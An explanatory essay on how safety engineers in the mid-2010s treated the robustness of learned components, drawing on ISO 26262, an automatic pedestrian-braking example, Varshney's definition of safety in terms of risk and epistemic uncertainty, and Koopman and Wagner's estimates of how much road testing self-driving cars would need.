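# How safety engineers understood machine learning robustness in the mid-2010s

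## Hazards, uncertainty and functional safety

Safety engineers work out how a machine could hurt people and show, with evidence, that its makers have reduced the danger to an acceptable level. Their methods took shape in fields such as aviation, railways and nuclear power, for parts that somebody had designed, such as a valve with a drawing or a program with a written specification. The methods are harder to apply to a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written program rules. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) dates the first work on verifying neural networks, one kind of learned component, to the 1990s. Around 2016, as learned components took on more of the work of driving, more engineers and researchers began to study the problem. Much of the discussion was about robustness, a word that software engineers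 and machine learning researchers use differently.

An automatic braking system for cars illustrates most of the ideas here. The car has a camera, a learned component detects pedestrians in the camera's images, and a program applies the brakes when a pedestrian is in the car's path. Some years later, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*) built a fully documented version called SMIRK, which runs only in a driving simulator, and published its code, its training data and the argument for its safety.

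### Training and testing a learned component

In SMIRK, a radar first detects an object ahead. If the car would hit it in under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, a mathematical function with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network outputs boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score. Training sets the parameters without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. The developers feed in images in which they know where the pedestrian is, compute the error in the output, shift every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeat. Borg and colleagues went through their training images ten times, adjusting the parameters after every eight images.

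A network can score well on its training images by learning details peculiar to them (overfitting), so testing requires different images. The simulator had only eight human figures, which Borg and colleagues divided between training and testing. The developers trained the network on three figures and ran their own tests on two more. They kept the last three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, for testing by engineers from another company who had taken no part in the development.

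Such a test produces an error rate. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99 percent of five-image sequences, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. The developers set the minimum confidence score for a detection at 0.448, which kept false alarms on the development data to about one per thousand images. With a lower threshold, the system would have missed fewer pedestrians but braked more often for false detections.

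These rates hold only for images like the test images. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and it can make pedestrian detectors much less accurate even when the change looks small. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on street scenes from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, then tested them on video from a car in Los Angeles. Without any malfunction, four detectors designed specially for pedestrians did more than 100 percent worse than the same designs trained on the Los Angeles data. A general-purpose object detector did about as well as if it had trained in Los Angeles, and Hasan and colleagues concluded that designers had fitted the specialized detectors too closely to particular benchmarks. The size of the loss therefore depends on the detector as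 well as the shift. When the detectors were trained on the sparse Los Angeles data and tested on the European streets, all of them got markedly worse. The problem was familiar in the mid-2010s. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) includes a warning that detectors trained on one dataset may not transfer well to others.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

SMIRK's simulated camera takes images 752 pixels wide across a 45-degree view. At 80 metres, the limit in most of its performance requirements, an adult appears about 19 pixels tall and five or six wide. If the adult is half hidden behind a parked van at dusk and the camera adds noise, the same pattern of pixels will sometimes come from a person and sometimes from a road sign. If it comes from a person in 60 percent of such cases, even a perfect detector that knows the odds can only report a 60 percent chance of a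 person. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the thing observed and is not reduced by more data of the same kind.

If an adult is lying on the road 15 metres ahead at noon, the image is sharp and any driver would recognise a person. But SMIRK's training images contain only upright people, and Borg and colleagues state that they did not design it for anyone sitting or lying down, so nobody knows what the network will output. This is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from missing knowledge, and more data or study could in principle reduce it. In this case, a few thousand images of people lying down might be enough. *Machine Learning* (2025) places this kind of uncertainty mostly in the model's parameters after training. Many different settings of the 7.5 million parameters would fit the images of upright people about equally well but could produce different outputs for the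 person lying down.

The border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the equipment. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that whether an uncertainty is reducible also depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. The uncertainty about the smudge at 80 metres is irreducible with this camera, but a sharper camera would remove much of it. The distinction is still useful to engineers because the remedies differ. A better sensor or a lower speed would help with the smudge, while the person on the ground calls for wider training data or a rule that keeps the car out of unfamiliar situations. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) counted safety requirements among the reasons their field had begun to insist on the distinction. By then, Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, had already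 included epistemic uncertainty in his definition of safety.

### From hazard to verification

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. For road vehicles, it is governed by ISO 26262, a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition, published in November 2011, covered passenger cars up to 3.5 tons. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles. The standard prescribes a process that runs from identifying hazards to verification, with no crash test or pass mark for the finished car.

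In functional safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. To find hazards, engineers list the system's functions and ask how each could go wrong. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) did this for a system that keeps a car in its lane, in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the American road safety regulator NHTSA. They applied seven guidewords to each of 24 functions, including "loss of function", "more than intended", "incorrect direction" and "not requested". This gave 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could endanger the vehicle, and after a second method of analysis they reduced the dangers to five hazards. In the braking example, "loss of function" gives a car that does not brake for a pedestrian in its path, and "not requested" gives a car that brakes hard when no one is there. Borg and colleagues call these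 hazards the missed pedestrian and ghost braking.

For each hazard, the engineers then set a safety goal, a top-level requirement that counters it. SMIRK's only safety goal is that the system shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which covers both missed pedestrians and false detections. Engineers refine such a goal step by step into requirements on particular parts. In SMIRK, the detector must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to impact. More detailed requirements specify 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres, a position correct to within half a metre, and a rate of ten images a second.

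Verification checks that the finished parts meet these requirements. Besides testing the network on its reserved images, Borg and colleagues ran the whole system through 38 simulated scenarios. In 25 of them, a pedestrian was on a collision course with the car, and in the other 13, the object on a collision course was a plain shape such as a sphere or a cone, for which the car must not brake. They chose the 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred at least once.

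The word "malfunctioning" narrows the definition of a hazard in ISO 26262. The scope of the 2011 edition, reproduced by the American standards institute ANSI, excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong with them. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared this definition with the American military's standard, which counts any condition that could lead to injury as a hazard, and noted that the narrower definition may leave out accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. ISO 26262 begins to fit machine learning poorly at this point, because a detector that misses a woman in an unusual coat may have worked as designed.

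### Grading the hazard

How much work a hazard calls for depends on its Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, a grade from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Engineers derive it from three ratings. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous; Becker and colleagues give E4 to situations that fill more than a tenth of operating time. Controllability, from C0 to C3, rates how easily the driver or others nearby could still avert the harm, with C1 for "simply controllable" and C3 for "difficult to control or uncontrollable". Becker and colleagues reproduce the standard's table, and for severity S3 its entries are these:

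| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (simple) | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 (normal) | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 (difficult or impossible) | A | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management, which means that ordinary good practice is enough. The sum of the three digits determines every rating in the table, including those for S1 and S2. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

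A car that drives mostly in city traffic is near pedestrians much of the time (E4), and a pedestrian it fails to detect may die (S3). With an attentive driver who can see the pedestrian and brake, controllability is C1 and the hazard is ASIL B. Without a driver, controllability is C3 and the hazard is ASIL D, even though the camera and network are the same.

Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability in automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, so they assumed C3 for cars at automation Levels 4 and 5, the two highest. Their rating for one hazard, steering too little to stay in the lane, rose from ASIL B at Level 1, where the system only assists the driver, to ASIL D at Level 3 and above. It was also ASIL D at Level 2 if the driver, who is supposed to supervise, had stopped paying attention. Borg and colleagues rated the controllability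 of ghost braking very low because the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

Meeting ASIL D costs more than meeting ASIL B. Salay and colleagues show the standard's list of methods for handling software errors, which includes independent parallel redundancy, where a separate channel does the same job. The standard makes no recommendation on this method at ASIL A or B but highly recommends it at D.

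Van Eikema Hommes thought the industry needed better data for its ratings of exposure and controllability, and a precise definition of "unreasonable risk". She suggested that software could be graded by severity alone, much as in aviation. Under that rule, failing to detect the pedestrian would get the same grade with or without a driver.

### The V model and the safety case

ISO 26262 arranges software development as a V. Engineers work down the left side, writing the software safety requirements, then designing the architecture, then designing and programming the individual units. They then work up the right side, testing the units, testing them in combination, and verifying the whole against the safety requirements. Each level of testing checks the software against the specification at the same level on the left, and engineers also check every design step against the one above it.

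All this assumes that the left side is complete. A tester must know the right output for any input, and an assessor must be able to trace each behaviour of the software to a requirement and from there to a hazard. This is feasible for the program that applies the brakes, which can be specified to send the brake signal when the object is a pedestrian and the time to collision is under four seconds, and not otherwise. No such specification exists for the detector. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a training set is not a substitute, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set is finite and not guaranteed to be representative.

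The process ends in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to Salay and Czarnecki, a safety case under ISO 26262 contains the hazards, the safety goals, how the goals were refined into requirements, the results of verification and testing, and an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. Completeness is the hardest part to support, because engineers can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. The stated setting matters as much as the evidence. SMIRK's is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Even for this narrow setting, the safety case needed 34 separate items of documentation and evidence.

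### Two meanings of robustness

Software engineers had long called a program robust if it kept behaving correctly under invalid inputs or stress. For example, a car's camera cable might come loose so that half of each image arrives black, or the processor might fall behind and images pile up. A robust program discards the damaged images, warns the driver that emergency braking is off, and keeps running. Testers can check this directly because the specification defines which images are valid.

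In machine learning, robustness means that performance holds up when the data change or when someone perturbs them. SMIRK's robustness requirements are of this sort, because the detector must find pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. A picture of a child in a red raincoat is a valid input, with the right format and number of pixels, so a detector that handles every corrupted image correctly could still miss children in raincoats. Only the error rate on many such pictures would reveal this weakness.

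One part of SMIRK combines the two meanings. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses each image and rebuilds it. Because it was trained on the same images as the detector, it rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. If the mean squared difference between the image and its copy exceeds 0.004, the software rejects the image and does not brake. It therefore treats unfamiliar data as a kind of invalid input, but with a statistical boundary instead of a written one. Rejecting the image is right if the object is a traffic cone, but wrong if it is a pedestrian who looks like nobody in the training data. Borg and colleagues also had to switch the check off for objects closer than ten metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

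### The people involved

Several groups took up these problems in 2016 or soon after. Varshney worked on them at IBM. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner came to them through work on testing self-driving cars. Salay and Czarnecki at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Simon Burton and others at the German car supplier Bosch, began publishing their analyses in 2017. AI safety researchers, who were writing research agendas on accidents and misaligned goals in present and future AI, had separately listed distributional shift as a problem.

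## In 2016, safety defined as reducing risk and epistemic uncertainty

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, took his definition of safety from Sven Ove Hansson and Niklas Möller, two philosophers in Stockholm who had studied how engineers in different industries prevent accidents. Risk analysts calculate risk by multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. Hansson (2006) argued in *Safe Design* that engineers do more than reduce risk in this sense, because they also take precautions that no such calculation would justify.

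Hansson gives the example of a ship that a convincing calculation shows to be almost unsinkable. According to the calculation, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are likely to save, and the money would save many more people elsewhere. Hansson thought a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People therefore believed it could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

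Decision theorists call a choice "under risk" if the chooser knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as at a roulette table, and "under uncertainty" if she does not know them or knows them only roughly. The words have different meanings in ordinary speech. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but runs no risk of being poisoned by one, because they are not.

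Hansson held that engineers almost always decide under uncertainty. They may know the failure rate of a familiar component well, but they have no meaningful probability for how people will react to a new design. Drivers with better brakes, for instance, have driven faster or braked later. Safety factors are an old way of coping with this uncertainty. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is designed to carry twice the heaviest load expected. The spare strength covers unexpectedly heavy loads and weak materials, which engineers can partly describe with probabilities. It also covers mistaken theories, unknown ways of failing and human error, which they cannot describe this way. Hansson found it hard to see how a calculation could be adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong.

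*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. It explained these practices as ways of reducing uncertainty as well as risk. Better knowledge does not by itself protect anyone, and Hansson had conceded that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, a goal about knowledge. But he argued that an engineer who chooses the less uncertain of two designs keeps the risks within stricter bounds.

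Varshney defined safety as "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". An unwanted outcome of a system has a cost that society can measure, sometimes with difficulty, and it counts as a harm only if that cost exceeds a threshold. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probability distribution is known. Under epistemic uncertainty, the distribution is unknown or only partly known because people lack knowledge that they could obtain in principle, though perhaps not in practice.

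This definition doesn't require a malfunction, so it covers the case of the woman in the unusual coat, which ISO 26262 leaves out. Varshney mainly wanted robustness to distributional shift. The word "robustness" was evidently unclear even then, since he thanked two colleagues for asking what he meant by it.

### Gaps in empirical risk minimisation

Machine learning has its own quantity called risk. Let *x* be an input, such as an image or a loan application, and *y* the correct output. A model is a function *h* that turns *x* into a prediction *h*(*x*). A loss function *L* measures how far the prediction is from the truth, for example by the squared difference (*h*(*x*) − *y*)². If inputs and correct outputs occur together with probability density *f*(*x*, *y*), the risk of the model is its expected loss:

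R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∬ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Nobody knows *f*. Developers have only *m* training examples, and they compute the average loss on those, which is the empirical risk:

Rₘ(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed from i = 1 to m

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function with the smallest average loss on the training examples. It is justified mathematically when the examples are independent draws from the distribution *f* and the set of candidate functions is not too rich, because the empirical risk then approaches the true risk for all candidates together as the number of examples, *m*, grows. To limit overfitting when examples are few, developers also restrict or penalise the function's complexity, which is known as structural risk minimisation.

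Varshney accepted that this method deals with the risk part of safety and credited it with innumerable successes. He objected that it does not deal with epistemic uncertainty and that its loss function does not measure harm.

The mathematics assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the data the model will process in use. If the two distributions differ in a known way, developers can correct for the difference. Suppose that scenes at dusk make up 5 percent of the training images but 20 percent of driving. The developers can then count each dusk image four times and every other image slightly less than once. They cannot make this correction if they do not know what distribution the training images came from. Varshney called this a form of epistemic uncertainty that matters greatly for safety, because a model trained on the wrong distribution can do much harm.

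Even examples from the right distribution leave gaps wherever inputs are rare. If a lender has never had an applicant over 75 with a high income and no credit history, the average loss contains no term for such a person. The model's prediction for her depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into that type of model. A linear model extends its straight line into the empty region, while a decision tree gives her the same answer as the applicants on the same branch. The two models could have the same empirical risk and give her opposite answers.

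The observed error rate also depends on how many cases a model is used on. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent will show a rate very close to 1 percent over a million predictions. A doctor who uses it on 20 patients has an 18 percent chance of at least one error, and a single error already makes the rate 5 percent. Varshney concluded that the loss in operation can be much larger than the true risk, even for the best possible model. This is a good reason not to rely on averages, but under the usual definitions most of this uncertainty is aleatoric rather than epistemic, because the doctor could know the probabilities exactly and still be unlucky.

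The loss function is a separate problem because it depends only on the prediction and the correct answer. It treats missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement as the same error as missing one 15 metres ahead in the car's lane. To represent harm to people, the loss would also have to depend on the input, as *L*(*x*, *h*(*x*), *y*). The same error would then exceed the threshold of harm for some inputs and not for others.

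Whose losses the developers count also matters. A loan applicant wants approval whether or not she is likely to repay. The lender wants to approve only those who will probably repay, and society wants the decisions to be fair to people of every race and gender. Varshney observed that the usual loss function represents the lender's view.

### Type A and Type B applications

Varshney divided the uses of machine learning into two types. Type A applications support decisions that can profoundly affect people's lives, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Type B applications have small consequences and run on a very large scale. His Type B examples were a video service that chooses a compression level every few seconds, a web portal that picks its top news story, and a speech transcription system that classifies sounds.

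The types differ in severity by definition, but Varshney found they also differ in epistemic uncertainty. A web portal can train on billions of data points, test alternatives on live users and judge the model by its average performance over millions of clicks. A hospital or a court often makes only a few predictions and cannot be sure its past cases resemble the next one. He therefore thought risk minimisation was enough for Type B, but Type A also needed the strategies of safety engineering.

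Self-driving cars fit this division badly. A car's object detector can have a huge training set and process ten images a second, like a Type B application, yet its errors can kill. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (October 2016), Varshney and Alemzadeh added cars, medical robots and power grids to the scheme as Type A, and argued that the range of possible situations is so vast that training examples cannot cover it even thinly.

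The same vastness makes it nearly impossible to list every outcome and ask people how severe it would be. Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh, his colleague at IBM, suggested estimating severity from records of past accidents, as they had done for medical devices using a large database of adverse events. American regulators received more than 10,000 reports of adverse events in robotic surgery between 2011 and 2013, most of them connected with malfunctions in the control system or the instruments. Surgeons were controlling these robots, so the reports document how badly surgery can go wrong but contain little about learned components.

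The August 2017 revision of *On the Safety of Machine Learning* dropped the letters A and B but kept the first version's three classes of application: cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control; decision sciences, where algorithms help people make important decisions; and data products, such as search and recommendation. Its examples include the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. Without the letters, readers can judge how severe each application's harms are separately from how much its developers know.

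One of the two cases from the decision sciences is a model that predicts which IBM employees will resign. When the developers collect the data, they have to label every current employee as having stayed, including those about to resign. Some of the training labels are therefore wrong, and testing the model on more data of the same kind would not reveal the errors.

The other case is a model for deciding on loans for solar panels in India. A lender learns whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them. If it refuses a family that would have repaid, the family goes without electric light and the mistake never appears in the lender's records. The model can therefore do well on the lender's loss function, which doesn't measure the harm to these applicants.

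### Four strategies from engineering

Varshney looked for a counterpart in machine learning to each of Möller and Hansson's four groups of principles.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by leaving hydrogen out of an airship rather than adding equipment to keep it from igniting. For machine learning, Varshney proposed using models that people can interpret and excluding features that do not cause the outcome. If a bank introduced a new application form just before a recession, the form's version number would predict default, and a complex model would use it without anyone noticing. If the model were a short list of rules, an analyst would see the version number and delete it, so the model could no longer fail by relying on it when the economy recovered.

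Deleting the feature resembles leaving out the hydrogen, but interpretability by itself only helps people find a hazard and doesn't remove it. It also works best with a few dozen meaningful features, whereas a detector with 7.5 million parameters takes in pixels, none of which is individually a cause of anything.

A safety reserve is a ratio or a difference between what a structure can bear and what it has to bear. Varshney's version starts from a set of conditions, written θ, when nobody knows which of them the model will meet or how often. Let R(h, θ) be the model's risk under condition θ, and R₀(θ) the lowest risk that any model could achieve there. The developers then look for the model that minimises one of these quantities:

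max over θ of R(h, θ) / R₀(θ), or max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R₀(θ)]

An invented example shows the effect. A pedestrian detector will be used in daylight and at dusk. The best achievable error rates are 2 percent in daylight and 10 percent at dusk. The averages in the table assume that 95 percent of cases are in daylight.

| Model | Daylight error | Dusk error | Average error | Largest excess over the best | Largest ratio to the best |
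|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 10 points | 2 |
| B | 3% | 13% | 3.5% | 3 points | 1.5 |
| C | 8% | 12% | 8.2% | 6 points | 4 |

Empirical risk minimisation selects A, which is perfect in daylight and poor at dusk. Either of Varshney's rules selects B. Model C shows why the rules compare each model with the best achievable error. C has the lowest error in its worst condition, 12 percent, but its error is five points higher than B's in daylight and only one point lower at dusk. The two rules can also disagree: a model with errors of 4 and 10 percent would beat B under the excess rule, with an excess of 2 points, but lose to B under the ratio rule, with a ratio of 2.

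The analogy with bridges is loose, despite the shared name. A bridge's safety factor measures its spare strength, so a larger factor is safer. Varshney's ratio measures how far the model falls short of the best one, so a smaller ratio is better and there is no reserve. The formula also needs a list of conditions and an estimate of the best error in each. It protects against not knowing how common dusk is, but not against a person lying on the road if nobody listed that condition. Hansson's bridge has some protection even against failures its designers never imagined.

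Varshney treated fairness as another kind of safety factor. He divided the expected loss in a protected group by the expected loss in everyone else, and suggested a minimum for the ratio, such as 4/5. That figure comes from rules about favourable decisions, under which a protected group should be hired or approved at least four-fifths as often as others. Because Varshney's ratio compares losses, it needs a maximum instead, such as 5/4, since a minimum would not prevent extra harm to the protected group. The printed formula also adds up each group's losses without dividing by the group's size, so a small group's total could be low even if its members were badly treated.

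Safe fail means a system remains safe when it fails. Electrical fuses work this way, as do the switches that stop a train when the driver lets go. The counterpart in machine learning is the reject option, where a model gives no prediction in doubtful cases and passes them to a person.

Deciding which cases are doubtful is difficult. A classifier divides possible inputs with a decision boundary, for example between applicants who will repay a loan and those who will not. Developers commonly treat inputs close to the boundary as doubtful and have the classifier reject them. This is sensible where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary runs where the two groups overlap and similar applicants have different outcomes. But in regions without training examples, the boundary's position is a product of inductive bias, so an input's distance from it means very little. The 75-year-old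 with no credit history might lie far from the boundary and receive a very confident answer that no data supports. Varshney recommended that a person always examine inputs with a rare combination of features, however confident the model appears.

This advice separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. Closeness to the decision boundary indicates aleatoric uncertainty, and having few similar examples indicates epistemic uncertainty. SMIRK later used an autoencoder to detect epistemic uncertainty. A loan officer can take a day to review a rejected application, but an emergency braking system must act too quickly for human review.

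Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core of the system, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney proposed software that guides its users, since the people who run Type A applications are often not specialists and can cause harm by choosing the wrong training data or testing the model badly. He also favoured publishing source code and data so that outsiders can look for hazards. They need both because the behaviour of a learned component depends as much on its data as on its code. But the data in medicine or lending are personal, and Varshney counted disclosing people's records as a safety issue.

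Hansson's earlier list included chains of independent barriers, such as a watertight hull backed up by lifeboats. Varshney did not give this principle a separate counterpart in machine learning. Yet this principle is arguably the easiest to apply to a car, where a radar and a camera can check each other and a simpler program can limit what the learned component does.

### Objections to the definition

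Many Bayesians deny that risk and uncertainty differ in kind. They hold that a rational person assigns a probability to every outcome, even if only as a degree of belief, and revises it as evidence comes in. Varshney briefly acknowledged this position but kept the distinction.

The disagreement can change which model an engineer picks. In the example above, A has the lower average error when dusk makes up less than 12.5 percent of cases. A Bayesian who is very unsure of the share, but whose best estimate is 10 percent, would choose A. An engineer following Varshney's rules would choose B whatever the share. The Bayesian can reply that the mistake is in how much harm each error is assumed to do. If an error at dusk did three times as much harm as one in daylight, B would have the lower expected harm even with dusk at 5 percent, and the engineer would not need a special rule for uncertainty.

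That reply works for harms that somebody has thought of and can quantify. It is weaker for Hansson's ship, where the calculation may be wrong in some way that nobody has identified. An engineer can assign a probability to that possibility, but would have little evidence for any particular number. Bayesians also have good reason to keep track of missing knowledge, because it helps them decide what further data would be worth collecting, and many methods of measuring epistemic uncertainty in neural networks are Bayesian. The distinction between risk and epistemic uncertainty therefore seems worth keeping for engineers, even if philosophers never settle whether it is fundamental.

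Varshney has kept this definition of safety. Slides for one of his talks (IBM Research, 2022) repeat the 2016 definitions of risk and epistemic uncertainty almost word for word. In *Safety*, a chapter published by Manning, he describes safety as minimising two types of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. He now groups risk with aleatoric uncertainty, and the headings pair aleatoric uncertainty with probability and epistemic uncertainty with "possibility". This makes the contrast sharper than in 2016, when aleatoric uncertainty appeared only in passing.

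A more practical weakness is that the definition does not say how to weigh risk against epistemic uncertainty. Varshney admitted that an interpretable or causal model may be less accurate when the training and test data come from the same distribution, but argued that it is still safer because it reduces epistemic uncertainty. His argument is fair in one respect, since an ordinary test cannot show the benefit of a model that holds up better after the distribution shifts. But if the interpretable model misses one more tumour in every hundred, the definition does not say how much protection against an unknown shift would make up for that known harm. A hospital could only measure this protection by testing both models on data from other hospitals, and the results would cover only the kinds of shift it had tested.

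Varshney and Alemzadeh also drew the boundary of harm in a questionable place. They considered an algorithm that shows someone an advertisement for a lower-paying job instead of a higher-paying one, which could leave her worse off years later. They did not regard "such a delayed and only hypothetical consequence as a safety issue". Yet their definition sets a minimum severity for harm but no time limit, and they counted loan approval as Type A even though a refused loan also does much of its damage later. Because the minimum applies to single outcomes, a small loss to each of a million people never counts, however large the total. Some boundary is necessary, or safety would include every social effect of software, but the paper gives no argument for requiring harm to be immediate.

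Varshney returned to this boundary in a Carnegie Council talk, *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, which starts from the same ideas of harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty. The question follows naturally from a definition of safety that already covers discrimination in lending.

No adversary appears in the definition or in the four strategies. The unknown conditions arise by accident, from data collection or from the world. Hansson had asked whether safe design in engineering generally should include protection against criminals and terrorists. The formula with the maximum over θ could in principle cover an attacker who always picks the worst condition, but the paper does not use it that way.

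Finally, a model is only one part of a system. *Safety*, a chapter in an online textbook from Carnegie Mellon University, recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and making the system around it safe. An engineer following that advice would focus less on whether model A or B has the smaller worst-case excess and more on what the car does when either is wrong. Varshney knew he had dealt only with predictions, and listed the other parts of the system as future work. He also wanted to distinguish nominal safety, whether a design meets the rules, from substantive safety, how it performs over the long term.

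### The four strategies in self-driving cars

In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019), from Texas A&M University and the chip maker NVIDIA, used the same four strategies to organise the techniques then available for driving. They thought the field was far from inherently safe AI. Under that heading they listed specification, transparency and formal verification as research problems, citing among others *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda by AI safety researchers. Interpretability methods had given some insight, and one showed that a steering network had learned to respond to lane markings, road edges and parked cars. But designers mostly used such methods to improve their networks, and nobody had shown that the explanations were complete enough for a safety assessment.

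This was a considerable retreat from Varshney's proposal. His first strategy was to use models that people can read, but none existed for camera images, so Mohseni and colleagues concentrated on safe fail and safety margins.

For safe fail, they wanted monitors that detect probable errors while the car is driving and then warn the driver or hand over control. One of their own monitors is a second network that predicts a steering network's errors. The developers run the steering network on images it was not trained on and record how far off each steering command is. They then train the second network to predict that error from maps of the image regions that most influenced the steering. In use, a high predicted error would trigger a warning.

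Another of their monitors adds extra outputs, called reject classes, to the last layer of an image classifier. The developers train the network first on labelled normal images and then on unlabelled images from elsewhere, so that it learns to assign strange inputs to the reject classes. In their tests, the network also rejected kinds of images that were not in its training data.

Such monitors are necessary because a network's own confidence is unreliable. Mohseni and colleagues cite a result that networks built from ReLUs, the most common type of internal unit, can become arbitrarily confident as inputs move further from the training data. This supports Varshney's warning about distance from the decision boundary and makes it more serious, since the most unfamiliar inputs may get the most confident answers. Estimating uncertainty properly was slow. One method needed 128 passes through a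 steering network for a single estimate, so processing ten images a second would require 1,280 passes a second.

They distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty less carefully than Varshney does. They describe aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty about unknown samples, although unfamiliar inputs are the standard example of epistemic uncertainty. An engineer who followed that description might look for a better camera when the car needed more varied training data.

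They also redefined the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training set and its performance on the road. Varshney had compared a model with the best possible one under the same conditions. The new definition is simpler because it doesn't require knowing the lowest achievable error, but it can be misleading. A model with error rates of 20 percent in training and 21 percent on the road has a smaller gap than one with rates of 1 and 5 percent, but is much more dangerous. To shrink the gap, they recommended training on more varied data, including artificially altered images and scenes in different weather. In one of their projects, they trained a detector for drones to ignore differences in weather, altitude and camera angle, and it did better than the ordinary version.

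A short discussion at the end covered procedural safeguards, mainly displays that show drivers the uncertainty in the car's detections. Both these displays and the advice to warn the driver depend on an attentive driver. A car without a driver has to reach a safe state on its own, for example by stopping at the roadside.

Mohseni and colleagues included snow, fog and faulty sensors under safety. They set aside deliberate attacks, such as small changes to an image designed to fool the network, as a matter of security. A follow-up survey, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), reduced the four strategies to three and used them to sort a much larger body of research.

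One of the two terms in their definition of the margin is hard to measure. Developers can compute the error on a training set in minutes, but they have to measure the error on the open road by driving, and the paper notes that this error could be higher than the error on any test set.

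## In 2016, the limits of road testing

In the mid-2010s, developers of self-driving cars tested their cars by driving them on public roads, usually with a trained operator ready to take over. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) calculated how much of this driving it would take to show that a car was safe. The amount was so large that they looked for other kinds of evidence and a different design for the car.

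### A billion hours between failures

Koopman and Wagner imagined a fleet of a million vehicles, each driven for an hour a day, and allowed one catastrophic failure across the fleet every 1,000 days. The fleet would drive a billion hours in that time, so the mean time between catastrophic failures would have to be at least a billion hours.

A billion hours of driving without a failure would still be weak evidence. If failures happen at random and independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is

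P(no failure) = e^(−λt)

A car with exactly one failure per billion hours has a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of driving a billion hours without one. A somewhat worse car could easily do the same by luck. For 95 percent confidence, the test has to be long enough that a car at the limit would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The test must last about three times the required mean time between failures, or three billion hours. A hundred test cars running day and night would need about 3,400 years. The million cars in the fleet, each driven about an hour a day, would need a little over eight years, but their passengers would be exposed to the risk of failure during that time.

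Good cars can also fail this test. A car that exactly meets the target has only a 5 percent chance of passing. A car must be about 4.3 times safer than the target to have an even chance, and about 28 times safer to have a 90 percent chance. If one failure occurs, the developers need about 4.7 billion hours in total to reach 95 percent confidence.

In the slides for their talk, Koopman and Wagner used a less demanding target, the safety record of New York's taxis. The city's 13,437 taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that caused death or serious injury, or one per 134 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that autonomous vehicles match that rate would take 401 million test miles without such a crash. The benchmark is itself uncertain because it rests on only seven crashes. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one per 65 million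 miles to one per 335 million.

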